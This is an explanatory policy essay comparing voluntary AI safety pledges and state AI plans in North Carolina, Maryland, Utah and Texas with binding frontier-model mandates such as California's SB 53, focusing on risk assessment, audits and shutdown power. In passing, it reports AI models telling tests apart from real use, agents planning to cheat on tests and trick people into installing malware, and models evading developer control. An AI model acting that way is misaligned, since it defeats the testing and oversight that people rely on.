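# Whether Voluntary Rules Can Replace Binding Safety Mandates for Frontier AI

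## Soft law, binding mandates and what a substitute would have to do

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, and governments have tried to make those companies careful through voluntary guidelines, technical standards and public pledges, or through laws with penalties. Some US states have also written AI plans, mainly to attract companies and encourage use of the technology, that place few or no duties on model developers. People disagree about whether such plans and pledges can replace binding law. The dispute centers on three things a law might require: that developers assess severe risks before releasing a model, that they submit to independent audits, and that somebody can shut a model down.

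### Frontier models and the harms in question

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained and adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Computing power is only a stand-in for capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, accepted the threshold as a starting point when it endorsed the bill, but warned that it might not cover some powerful models.

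SB 53 also defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Discriminatory decisions, fake images and lost jobs fall outside the definition, however serious they are.

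The evidence for these harms is uneven. On weapons, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Cyberattacks using AI are already happening. Anthropic says that it disrupted the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in late 2025, and that in 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source projects. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is the most speculative of the three harms. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones.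 They also found that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use, which is a problem for any rule that relies on tests.

### From pledge to license

*“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. Private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programs all qualify. So does Executive Order 14409, a June 2026 order inviting companies to submit unreleased models for federal review. *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) calls the order a "textbook example" of soft law. A voluntary commitment, which is a narrower category, is a company's public promise about its own conduct that it may change or drop without legal penalty. A binding mandate is a legal duty enforced by a penalty or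 a court order.

These categories are ranges on a scale, with pledges at the bottom. Many frontier developers have a safety framework, a written policy on how they assess severe risks and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary, and published a third version in February 2026.

An outside body writes a standard, and companies choose whether to adopt it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, works this way, as does ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A safe harbor adds a legal reward for following a standard. Liu notes that Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut and Utah give organizations a defense against data-breach lawsuits if their security programs follow a recognized standard such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. An organization may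 still ignore the standard, but it then faces any such lawsuit without that defense.

The weakest binding rule is a transparency mandate. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but leaves most of its content to them, so a developer can comply by setting a lax threshold and keeping to it. Under a substantive duty, the lawmaker decides what conduct is required. New York City's Local Law 144, which *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) covers, bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a recent independent bias audit. A license is the strictest form, because the product stays off the market until an agency approves it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls AI-enabled medical devices this way.

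An instrument's legal status does not always match its practical effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts instruments strictly by formal status, which keeps the categories clear but misses cases like NIST's cybersecurity framework. The framework was voluntary when NIST issued it in 2014. Three years later, according to Liu, a presidential order and a budget office memo gave federal agencies 90 days to report on how they were implementing it, without any new law from Congress, and agencies that did poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Small differences in statutory wording can also make a standard more binding. California requires developers to publish their approach to outside standards, whereas some bills covered in Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* would require them to implement a framework that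 incorporates those standards.

### Risk assessment, audit and shutdown

The three requirements came into the US debate together through SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

Risk assessment before release means finding out what a model could help malicious users do while the developer can still withhold it. A developer might give laboratory tasks to two groups of novices, only one of which has access to the model, and measure whether that group gets further. The developer then uses the result to apply a rule such as "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place", a form that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces to the writer Holden Karnofsky. The hard part is deciding whether the model has X. Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology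 tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models were available before they finished.

An independent audit checks whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires. In the biology example, the auditor would ask for the test records, confirm that the developer tested the version it released, and check that the promised filters were running on launch day. Such an audit can succeed even if nobody knows exactly how dangerous the model is. Audits are needed because a developer that takes its own results seriously may have to pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* summarizes the legal scholar Jonas Schuett's argument that this gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Schuett proposed an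 internal audit function. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardized external audits of safety frameworks.

Shutdown capability is a developer's technical and organizational ability to stop a model it controls, while shutdown authority is a government's legal power to order the stop. Suppose a coding agent starts breaking into other companies' servers on a Sunday night. The developer has the capability if somebody on duty knows where the copies are running and can cut them off in minutes. Authority matters when the developer could act but would rather not. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats technical safeguards and institutional authority as joint conditions for correcting an AI system. The paper contrasts the FDA, which can recall a device or withdraw its authorization, with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before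 release but, as of early 2026, could not block a release it considered unsafe.

Governments sometimes restrict AI models under laws written for another purpose. In June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to suspend all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order cannot retrieve an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, because the developer does not control the copies.

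### The case for soft law

Supporters of soft law argue first that AI develops faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, which Marchant calls the pacing problem. AI also cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, so no existing regulator is the obvious one to lead. Soft law can start sooner, change without a formal rulemaking, run in several versions at once, and apply across national borders. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled that some people had insisted 15 years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* likens soft law to a "living laboratory" in which policymakers can test an idea such as algorithmic auditing before writing it into statute.

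Technical expertise is another argument for voluntary rules. Agencies often lack the staff, or the closeness to industry, needed to regulate AI, and companies that help write the rules have less reason to fight them. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argued in 2023 that top-down mandates were unlikely to work while people were still learning by trial and error how to keep AI systems in line with human values. It preferred professional best practices and audits, with existing law to deal with harms afterwards. Google, itself a frontier developer, wants something more structured. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes an industry-backed organization under federal oversight that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary independent audits.

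Marchant acknowledges that the "good guys" comply with soft law while the "bad guys" do not, that its language is often vague, and that a program can serve as whitewash. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant collected 634 AI soft-law programs and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they were carried out. The collection covers AI of every kind, so the figure is not a measure of frontier safety frameworks. The programs that worked better tended to have indirect enforcement. For example, leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards.

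That example depends on a gatekeeper who controls something the researchers need. Insurers, business customers or cloud providers might fill that role for AI, but nothing guarantees that they will insist on compliance. Marchant also observed that guidelines are harder to sustain when following them hurts profits, and delaying a finished frontier model would hurt profits.

### The case for binding law

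Enforceability is the plainest argument for binding mandates. Liu points out that only reputation and public scrutiny hold a company to a voluntary review, and Pasqua expects firms to ignore guidelines when commercial or political pressure is strong enough. California's legislature gave a more specific reason in the findings of SB 53. It acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

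Another argument for binding rules is that competition can weaken voluntary ones. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that, without a law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." Five months later it dropped its own pledge to pause development if a model's capabilities outran safety research. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

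A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, and Anthropic stood to gain from SB 53, which would mostly hold its competitors to practices it already followed. But the argument does not depend on Anthropic's sincerity. A developer that expects to fall behind its competitors by keeping a promise has a reason to weaken it. A legal duty that applies to every competitor removes much of that reason, although developers outside the law's reach remain a problem.

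Marchant counts reassuring the public among the important secondary functions of regulation and concedes that soft law does less of it. Liu cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center report in which 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. The second figure is poor support for the argument that binding rules would reassure the public, since people who doubt the government as a regulator may take little comfort from a statute.

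Many writers want soft law to serve as a trial run for binding rules. Liu agrees but also shows how this process can stall. In 2012 the Obama administration published a voluntary Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights and said it would work with Congress to turn the principles into law, but no one in Congress sponsored the 2015 draft bill. For cybersecurity, the executive branch could use its power over agency budgets and federal contracts, but for privacy it had no comparable power over private companies across the whole economy.

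### What "substitute" means

Four questions help compare a voluntary rule with a binding one: who sets the standard, who checks compliance, what follows a breach, and who can order a stop. For example, an invented company, Tarn AI, might promise on its website not to release any model that gives novices meaningful help toward a biological weapon until safeguards block that help.

Tarn sets the standard. Its staff decide what counts as meaningful help, and its managers can reword the promise whenever they like. Tarn also does the checking, since nobody outside sees the test results unless the company shares them. A breach might bring bad press, resignations or lost customers. A consumer protection agency could perhaps act if the promise had deceived the public, which Marchant lists among the indirect ways of enforcing soft law. But if Tarn amends the promise before it releases the model, it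 has not broken its word. The promise also gives nobody outside Tarn the power to order a stop.

Real pledges have similar gaps. Rost tested the laboratories' voluntary commitments against a standard account of accountability, in which outsiders can observe conduct and a competent body can demand reasons for it and impose consequences. Rost found none of these three elements working. This is one analyst's judgment, but readers can check its basis.

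To substitute for a mandate, Tarn's promise would have to keep a dangerous model off the market until the safeguards work, without legal compulsion. If the tests show an obvious danger and Tarn's nearest rival is a year behind, Tarn will probably wait, and a law would add little. But a mandate exists for situations in which the results are ambiguous, a rival launches in two weeks and Tarn is running short of money. If Tarn breaks its promise in such a situation, the promise has not replaced the mandate, even if Tarn kept its word on every earlier release.

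Private arrangements could strengthen the promise. A standards body could define meaningful help, a contract could open the test records to an auditor, and a cloud provider could reserve the right to cut off Tarn's computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines self-regulation by companies that run AI models for others, finds that enforcement depends on reputation, contract and pressure between firms, and that a company's attestations are meaningless without a trusted outside verifier. The same four questions apply to binding law, and a statute that no official has the staff to enforce may protect people no better than the promise on Tarn's website. Even the FDA, whose powers Rost rates as strong, has had to recall devices it had already authorized.

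## State AI plans built around innovation: roadmaps and sandboxes

Many state AI plans put no requirements on AI developers, even though states can pass laws and levy fines. Such plans may be no stronger a safeguard than a promise on a company's website. North Carolina's roadmap mostly gives work to the state's own agencies, and Maryland's framework is a governor's statement of principles. Utah and Texas run programs that offer companies temporary exemptions from some rules, and Texas also provides a defense against certain lawsuits.

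### North Carolina's roadmap

Governor Josh Stein created the North Carolina AI Leadership Council by executive order in September 2025. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology, in *AI Leadership Council*, describes the council's job as guiding the responsible use of AI "in state government". The council released a plan on July 1, 2026. The Governor's Office, in *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap* (2026), presented the plan as a way to protect residents, prepare workers and keep the state's standing as a top place for business.

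The state secretaries of information technology and commerce chaired the North Carolina AI Leadership Council. The council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* lists members including executives from SAS, IBM Consulting and Bank of America, university researchers, state legislators, a vice president of the state AFL-CIO and the justice department's head of consumer protection. It lists nobody from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

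The roadmap has 17 goals and 25 recommendations, each with a named owner and a deadline between September 2026 and December 2028. By September 2026, the information technology department should set minimum standards that an AI tool must meet before an agency deploys it. By December 2026, it should publish the government's high-risk uses of AI and give residents a way to comment. Later deadlines cover free AI training in all 100 counties, job-related credentials for more than 50,000 residents, and a standard for proving that official messages are authentic.

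These are recommendations, and the council set no penalty for missing a deadline. It will meet quarterly and publish a second report in June 2027. Some of the work is already mandatory, because Stein's executive order requires each cabinet agency to set up an AI oversight team. The council's chairs acknowledged that most of the recommendations would require moving money from existing budgets and that others would need new funds. They also asked for support from the legislature, which a governor's council cannot direct.

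That legislature would have to create any new duties for private companies. The council wants a package of bills in 2027 on child safety, privacy and fraud against older people, including a standard duty of care and designs that do not encourage addiction. A frontier developer whose chatbot teenagers use might have to comply. But such a law would govern how the chatbot interacts with children, so the developer could comply and still sell a model that helps a novice make a weapon.

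The council's roadmap includes versions of risk assessment, audit and shutdown, but applies them to state agencies' use of AI and to data centers rather than to frontier models. It recommends risk tiers, mitigation plans and regular security tests for the AI tools that agencies use. It also recommends that independent evaluators report publicly on data centers' effects on land, water, energy and health. For emergencies, it calls for written procedures for bypassing or overriding AI systems, with staff trained to do critical work by hand. An official following those procedures could disconnect a failing AI system from a state benefits office, but the developer could still supply the same model to everyone else.

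The council warned of more speculative dangers, including that autonomous agents can be manipulated or "go rogue", and responded by preparing the state to keep running. It also proposed giving startups and universities access to computing power in exchange for commitments that include taking part in safety research. That could produce useful research, but a frontier developer with its own data centers has little reason to accept the offer.

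A plan of this kind is unlikely to draw federal opposition. According to notes from a meeting of the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, a federal executive order threatened the funding of states whose AI policies were inconsistent with a federal framework, but the council's work did not conflict with the order.

### Maryland's framework

Maryland Governor Wes Moore announced an AI framework on September 22, 2026. The Maryland Governor's Office described it in *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders* as the administration's core principles for developing, deploying and regulating AI, with communities, workers and children at the center. The office said Moore was acting "in the absence of federal guardrails". Wood (2026) called it a series of proposals in *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*.

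The framework's stated scope covers both the development and use of AI, so it is broad enough to include frontier developers. But a governor's principles do not bind private companies, and a proposed regulation becomes binding only when the legislature passes it or an agency with the necessary power adopts it. Until then, a developer that ignores the framework faces no penalty.

Maryland's older rules are binding, but only on the state government. Moore signed an executive order in January 2024 directing agencies to follow principles such as fairness, privacy, safety and accountability when they use AI, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). In *Using AI Responsibly*, the State of Maryland treats those principles as the baseline for all of its AI policies. North Carolina's council held up Maryland as an example of openness because Maryland's public dashboard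 lists 75 uses of AI and 52 systems.

The word "sandbox" has two meanings in state AI plans. Utah and Texas have regulatory sandboxes, legal arrangements in which the state relaxes specified rules for a company for a limited time and monitors the results. Maryland's sandbox, as the Governor's Office describes it in *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab*, is a controlled computing environment where state agencies can try out AI tools. North Carolina's council recommended building sandboxes of this second kind.

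### Utah's mitigation agreements

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's commerce department. The office runs a "learning laboratory" to study AI products with their makers and advise the legislature on what rules the state needs. A participating company can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes enforcement of particular rules while the company tests its product.

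A startup might build a chatbot that counsels teenagers, and its lawyers might worry that the state will accuse it of practicing therapy without a license. To get an agreement, the startup must show that it has the expertise and money to run a responsible test. It must also show that the chatbot could bring consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks, that it has a plan for monitoring and reducing those risks, and that the test is suitably small and short. The agreement then limits who may use the chatbot and where, and lists the safeguards. In return, the startup might get a lower fine, time to fix a violation before any penalty, or agreed terms on when it must compensate users.

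As enacted in 2024, the act allowed an agreement to run for 12 months, with one 12-month extension. A participant must immediately tell the office about any consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorized use of data, and the office may remove it from the program as a result.

ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, signed the first agreement. In January 2026 Utah announced another with Doctronic, whose system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Each company applies AI to one licensed profession, and neither is a frontier developer.

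Within those limits, the state has leverage. If Utah ends an agreement, a company that was relying on it must stop the activity or face the ordinary rules. This works because a rule already restricted the activity. The 2024 act does not restrict the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, so a frontier developer has no such rule to seek relief from, and the office has no relief to withdraw.

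The laboratory can also lead to binding law. The office studied mental-health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed HB 452, which restricts the sale of users' health information and requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Pasqua hoped that trials would lead to statutes in this way. The approach suits products that a state can try out on a small group of consenting users. But testing whether a model helps people build biological weapons requires secure facilities and specialist staff, and a state can learn little about that risk by releasing the model in one county.

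### The Texas act

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a binding law with penalties, in June 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. An earlier draft from the same sponsor, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. The final act dropped those duties and mostly bans a few kinds of intentional misconduct.

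The act bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime. It also bans systems intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and systems built solely to violate constitutional rights or produce child sexual abuse material. Other provisions restrict government agencies, for instance by forbidding them to score citizens on their social behavior.

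Only the state attorney general can enforce these bans. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards. The attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice before suing, and the company avoids the lawsuit if it fixes the problem and documents the fix in that time. Otherwise a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, and the court can also order the company to stop.

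The act's safe harbor refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the profile or another recognized framework. The safe harbor also covers violations the company discovers through outside feedback or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This wording is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they describe the safe harbor as protection for companies that follow NIST.

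The Texas defense has some value for safety. The NIST profile lists assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a risk to manage, so a company that follows it should at least consider the harms that SB 53 targets. But companies have more reason to use a safe harbor when it removes more liability. Ohio's data-breach defense is useful because any company can suffer a breach and be sued. The Texas defense gives a careful frontier developer little incentive because it covers liability for intentional misconduct, which such a developer hardly expects to face.

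If a developer releases a model without running its biology tests and a customer uses the model to make a pathogen, the developer has been careless but did not aim to encourage a crime. A model that escapes its developer's control would raise a similar difficulty, since nobody intended the result. The act also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way.

The Texas sandbox is more generous than Utah's. The state's Department of Information Resources can admit a company for up to 36 months and extend the period for good cause. An applicant must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, plan for adverse consequences, and show that it complies with federal AI law. During the test, the company can operate without a license that state law would otherwise require, and the attorney general and state agencies cannot punish it for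 breaking the rules the program waives. The department cannot waive the act's own bans.

Participants report every quarter on how their systems perform, how they are reducing risks and what users say. The department must tell the legislature each year how many companies take part. If a test endangers the public, the state can remove the company from the program. The program therefore provides a form of risk assessment, but only for companies that join. Frontier developers don't need to apply, because they can already release general-purpose models in Texas without it.

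### The case for leaving developers alone

Supporters of these plans argue that broad duties would fall hardest on companies that pose little danger. In 2025 the Virginia legislature passed HB 2094, which would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to guard against discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. *The AI Blueprint States Can’t Afford to Ignore* (Loesel, 2025), written for the free-market James Madison Institute in Florida, quotes his objection that the bill burdened startups "that lack large legal compliance departments."

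The objection is reasonable for laws that cover small companies, but it has little bearing on frontier mandates. A bank can spread the cost of an impact assessment over millions of customers, while a company with eight employees might spend a month's work on one, so legal duties could protect established firms from new competitors. Training a frontier model, however, costs far more than a small startup can raise. SB 53 puts its main duties on large frontier developers, and a lawmaker who shares Youngkin's concern can exempt small firms without exempting Google.

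Youngkin also argued that the bill did not account for how quickly the industry changes. Maryland offers some support for this, since Governor Moore told Sloan (2026), in *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*, that parts of his own 2024 executive order were "antiquated now". Colorado is a better example because it had passed a statute. According to *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance* (Sofi, 2026), the state repealed one of the country's first comprehensive AI laws and replaced it with a narrower one focused on disclosure, which takes effect in January 2027.

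A governor can replace an executive order quickly, while Colorado's legislators had to reopen a political dispute to change their statute. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no statute, because a law can require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and leave the choice of test to someone who can update it.

Loesel also objects to the number of state rules. By Loesel's count, state and local governments introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, up from 635 the year before. Loesel quotes President Trump's warning that with 50 sets of rules "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules", and urges states to use the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 as their blueprint. The plan put states with burdensome rules at risk of losing AI-related federal money.

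Counting proposals exaggerates the burden, since most never become law and many do not affect developers. North Carolina's council cites a Future of Privacy Forum survey of 210 AI bills in 42 states in 2025, most of which concerned the government's own use of AI. Loesel also writes that governors of both parties vetoed the sweeping bills, but Colorado's governor signed that state's bill. A confusing patchwork would still burden companies, especially one that has to answer the same question in ten formats. Loesel's argument supports a single national standard, but it gives no reason to think a state roadmap could replace one.

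States also compete for investment, and North Carolina's council says it hopes to attract companies, talent and money. A state that regulates alone may fear losing them to its neighbors. Whether a company can escape a rule by moving depends on how the legislature writes it. The Texas act applies to anyone who does business in the state or makes a product that Texans use, so a developer with Texan users could not avoid it by putting its headquarters in Oklahoma. The fear is more justified when a rule applies only to companies with offices or laboratories in the state.

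Loesel makes a stronger case against mandatory audits that would have to ensure an AI system never discriminates. Loesel calls this technically infeasible, and no auditor could honestly certify it. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework is less demanding.

### The gaps in safety, and the replies

The lead sponsors of the country's main frontier AI laws think the danger has become more urgent. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, which the New York State Assembly published in early September 2026, they cited reports of AI agents planning to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They wrote that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers cannot reliably prevent such behavior. The sponsors were defending their own legislation, but North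 Carolina's council had mentioned the danger of rogue agents two months earlier in a plan that did not defend any such law.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills with foreign rules for frontier developers and found four recurring measures: a safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk of catastrophe. None of the four state programs imposes any of these on frontier developers in general. Utah and Texas ask sandbox applicants to assess risk, but only for the product they want to test.

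Most states can reply that they have no frontier developer to regulate. Center Forward (2026) calls California the home of the world's leading AI companies, and Sloan notes that states have limited power over a technology that crosses national borders. A legislature in Maryland or Utah might reasonably decide that it has no staff to judge a biology test performed in San Francisco. It may not need them, because when a developer assesses a model to comply with California law, a hospital in North Carolina that uses the same model also benefits.

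This is a good reason for North Carolina not to copy SB 53. It also shows that North Carolina depends on California's binding law, and that its own plan would offer much less protection if Congress displaced that law or California repealed it. The reach of the Texas act shows that a state without a local developer still has power to act.

There is a more practical argument for not requiring an outside check. Bengio and colleagues found no standardized audits that a state could adopt, so a state that required an audit might get an expensive document of uncertain value. The Texas attorney general can at least demand information from a company, but only after somebody complains. Waiting for a complaint is reasonable when a chatbot misleads customers, but it is too late when a model's first serious misuse could kill people. North Carolina's council saw the value of independent evaluation when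 it recommended outside monitors for data centers, though water and electricity use are much easier to measure than a model's ability to help an attacker.

Reporting of accidents and near misses is patchy. Utah requires companies in its laboratory to report immediately, and Texas requires participants in its program to report every quarter, but neither program requires reports from developers outside it. North Carolina plans to share warnings about AI-related cyber threats with local governments, other states, federal agencies and private partners. This network might detect an attack on a county's computers within hours, but its members would not learn that a developer had found an unreleased model trying to evade its controls unless the developer chose to tell someone. California's law does require incident reports.

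North Carolina's emergency procedures partly make up for the lack of any power to stop a dangerous model. If a model attacks state systems, staff who can disconnect their own AI tools and process benefit claims by hand will limit the damage, no matter which company built the model, where it is based, or whether the model's weights are open. A law aimed at developers would not prepare county clerks to work without the software. But the procedures protect only the services that follow them. If the same model attacked a private hospital or a power company, only its developer, or somebody able to give the developer an order, could stop it at the source.

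Critics also find these plans too focused on the state's own use of AI, but Sofi's evidence suggests that the subject deserves the attention. One survey Sofi cites found that by late 2024, employees in 82% of state chief information officers' organizations were using generative AI every day. Another found that only 24% of states had data governance in place for it.

New York has the opposite gap from North Carolina. Its law covers frontier developers but, as Sofi points out, not the state's own AI tools. In April 2026 the governor announced that an assistant built on Google's Gemini would expand from a 1,200-person pilot to more than 100,000 state workers. A year earlier, the state comptroller had found that New York's AI policy gave agencies too little guidance. The public announcement included no explanation of what Google could do with the text employees typed in.

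Pennsylvania had started by regulating its own use of AI. It set up a governing board in 2023 and negotiated a binding union agreement whose protections include a ban on using AI in disciplinary decisions. Employees must also finish their training before they can log in. Rules like these protect workers and residents from their government's careless use of AI, which no frontier safety law would do. Frontier safety laws address different dangers, so neither kind of rule can replace the other.

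A state could fairly say that its roadmap was never meant to regulate frontier developers. Stein asked the North Carolina council for advice on literacy, governance and the use of AI in the state, and the council gave it, so it would be unfair to judge the roadmap by whether it prevents biological attacks. But anyone who cites such a plan as a reason not to pass a frontier law cannot use this defense, because it depends on the plan having had a different purpose.

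### What the governors asked for in November 2026

Several of the same governors have since asked for stronger rules on advanced models. On October 1, 2026, Moore announced a bipartisan group to respond to threats from AI, telling Sloan that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while Washington failed to lead. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) presented the group's principles on November 22. Moore, Stein, Spencer Cox of Utah and Mike Braun of Indiana led the group, which they called the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Three of the four came from states with the plans described above.

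*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors want the federal government to deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI, and states to govern how people and organizations use it within the states' own areas of responsibility. They say safeguards should match credible evidence of risk, and officials should review them as the technology changes. The governors also want federal and state rules that avoid duplication and do not favor large companies over small ones.

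Stanciuc adds, citing Bloomberg, that the plan calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. Both measures are among the main things missing from the state programs, and the governors evidently did not think roadmaps and sandboxes made them unnecessary. They also urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to work with states on national standards.

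The principles are themselves soft law, so the four governors' agreement doesn't bind any developer. The proposed split between development and use is also awkward, because one failure can involve both. If a frontier model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, its developer may have tested it badly and the hospital may have left a known flaw unrepaired. A federal rule on development and a state rule on use could each cover part of the failure, but only if both rules exist. Because the governors leave development to the federal government, their residents' protection depends on Congress, whose inaction was Moore's reason for forming the group.

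### What the plans omit and what other law covers

A gap in a state plan matters less where another law fills it. North Carolina's justice department already uses consumer protection law against unfair and deceptive AI practices. Utah's 2024 act prevents a company from escaping a consumer protection claim by blaming its AI for a false statement. Youngkin's veto message similarly pointed to existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel. For ordinary harms like these, a state can often rely on law that predates generative AI.

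Most of that law applies only after harm has occurred, so it is of little use against a catastrophe. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to do some work in advance, which also benefits people in other states. A plan that relies on those laws leaves risk assessment to others, which may be sensible. A law that provides the power to stop a dangerous model is harder to find. Even the federal government had to rely on export controls to suspend Anthropic's models, and none of the four states has given an official a general power to stop one.

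| Program | Risk assessment | Independent audit | Shutdown | Left to other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina roadmap | Recommended for agencies' own AI tools; omitted for frontier models | Recommended for data centers' local effects; omitted for developers | Recommended override procedures for state systems; no authority over developers | Deceptive AI practices, under consumer protection law |
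| Maryland framework | No enforceable duty; principles and proposals only | No enforceable duty | No legal authority created | Agencies' own use of AI, under the 2024 executive order |
| Utah mitigation agreements | Required of applicants, for the product on trial | No general audit duty; the state oversees participants | The state can end the relief; no general power over frontier models | Deceptive statements made by AI, under consumer protection law |
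| Texas act | Required of sandbox applicants; omitted for frontier models generally | Omitted; the attorney general can investigate complaints | Courts can stop banned conduct; no general power over dangerous models | Careless development, under ordinary liability law |

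## The 2023 White House commitments and the companies' own safety policies

Where a state puts no duties on frontier developers, its residents depend partly on what those developers have promised. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises, eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The largest developers have since written longer safety policies, and some have weakened theirs.

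### What the companies promised in 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments. The first is red-teaming, or adversarial testing, in which companies would have their own staff and outside experts test for risks involving biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself. Companies would also work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and with governments. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers needed to run a copy, from theft, and they would reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered identifying AI-generated audio and images, publicly reporting each model's capabilities and limits, researching social harms such as discrimination, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

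The 2023 White House commitments included red-teaming, a form of risk assessment, and their preamble described a duty to make sure products are safe before release. But none of the eight commitments specified a test result that should keep a model off the market, provided for an auditor, or gave anyone the power to stop a release. A company that found its model could help novices make a pathogen might have published a summary of the finding and released the model anyway, without clearly breaking its commitments.

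The scope was also narrow. The July commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company well behind the frontier could have greatly improved its model without the commitments covering it. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. This extended coverage to companies behind the frontier, but could still exclude a smaller model that was unusually good at biology.

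The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify who decides when that has happened, or whether a state law such as SB 53 would count. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations and said new laws and enforcement would be necessary. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the commitments were never part of that order and stayed in place.

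### Scoring the signatories

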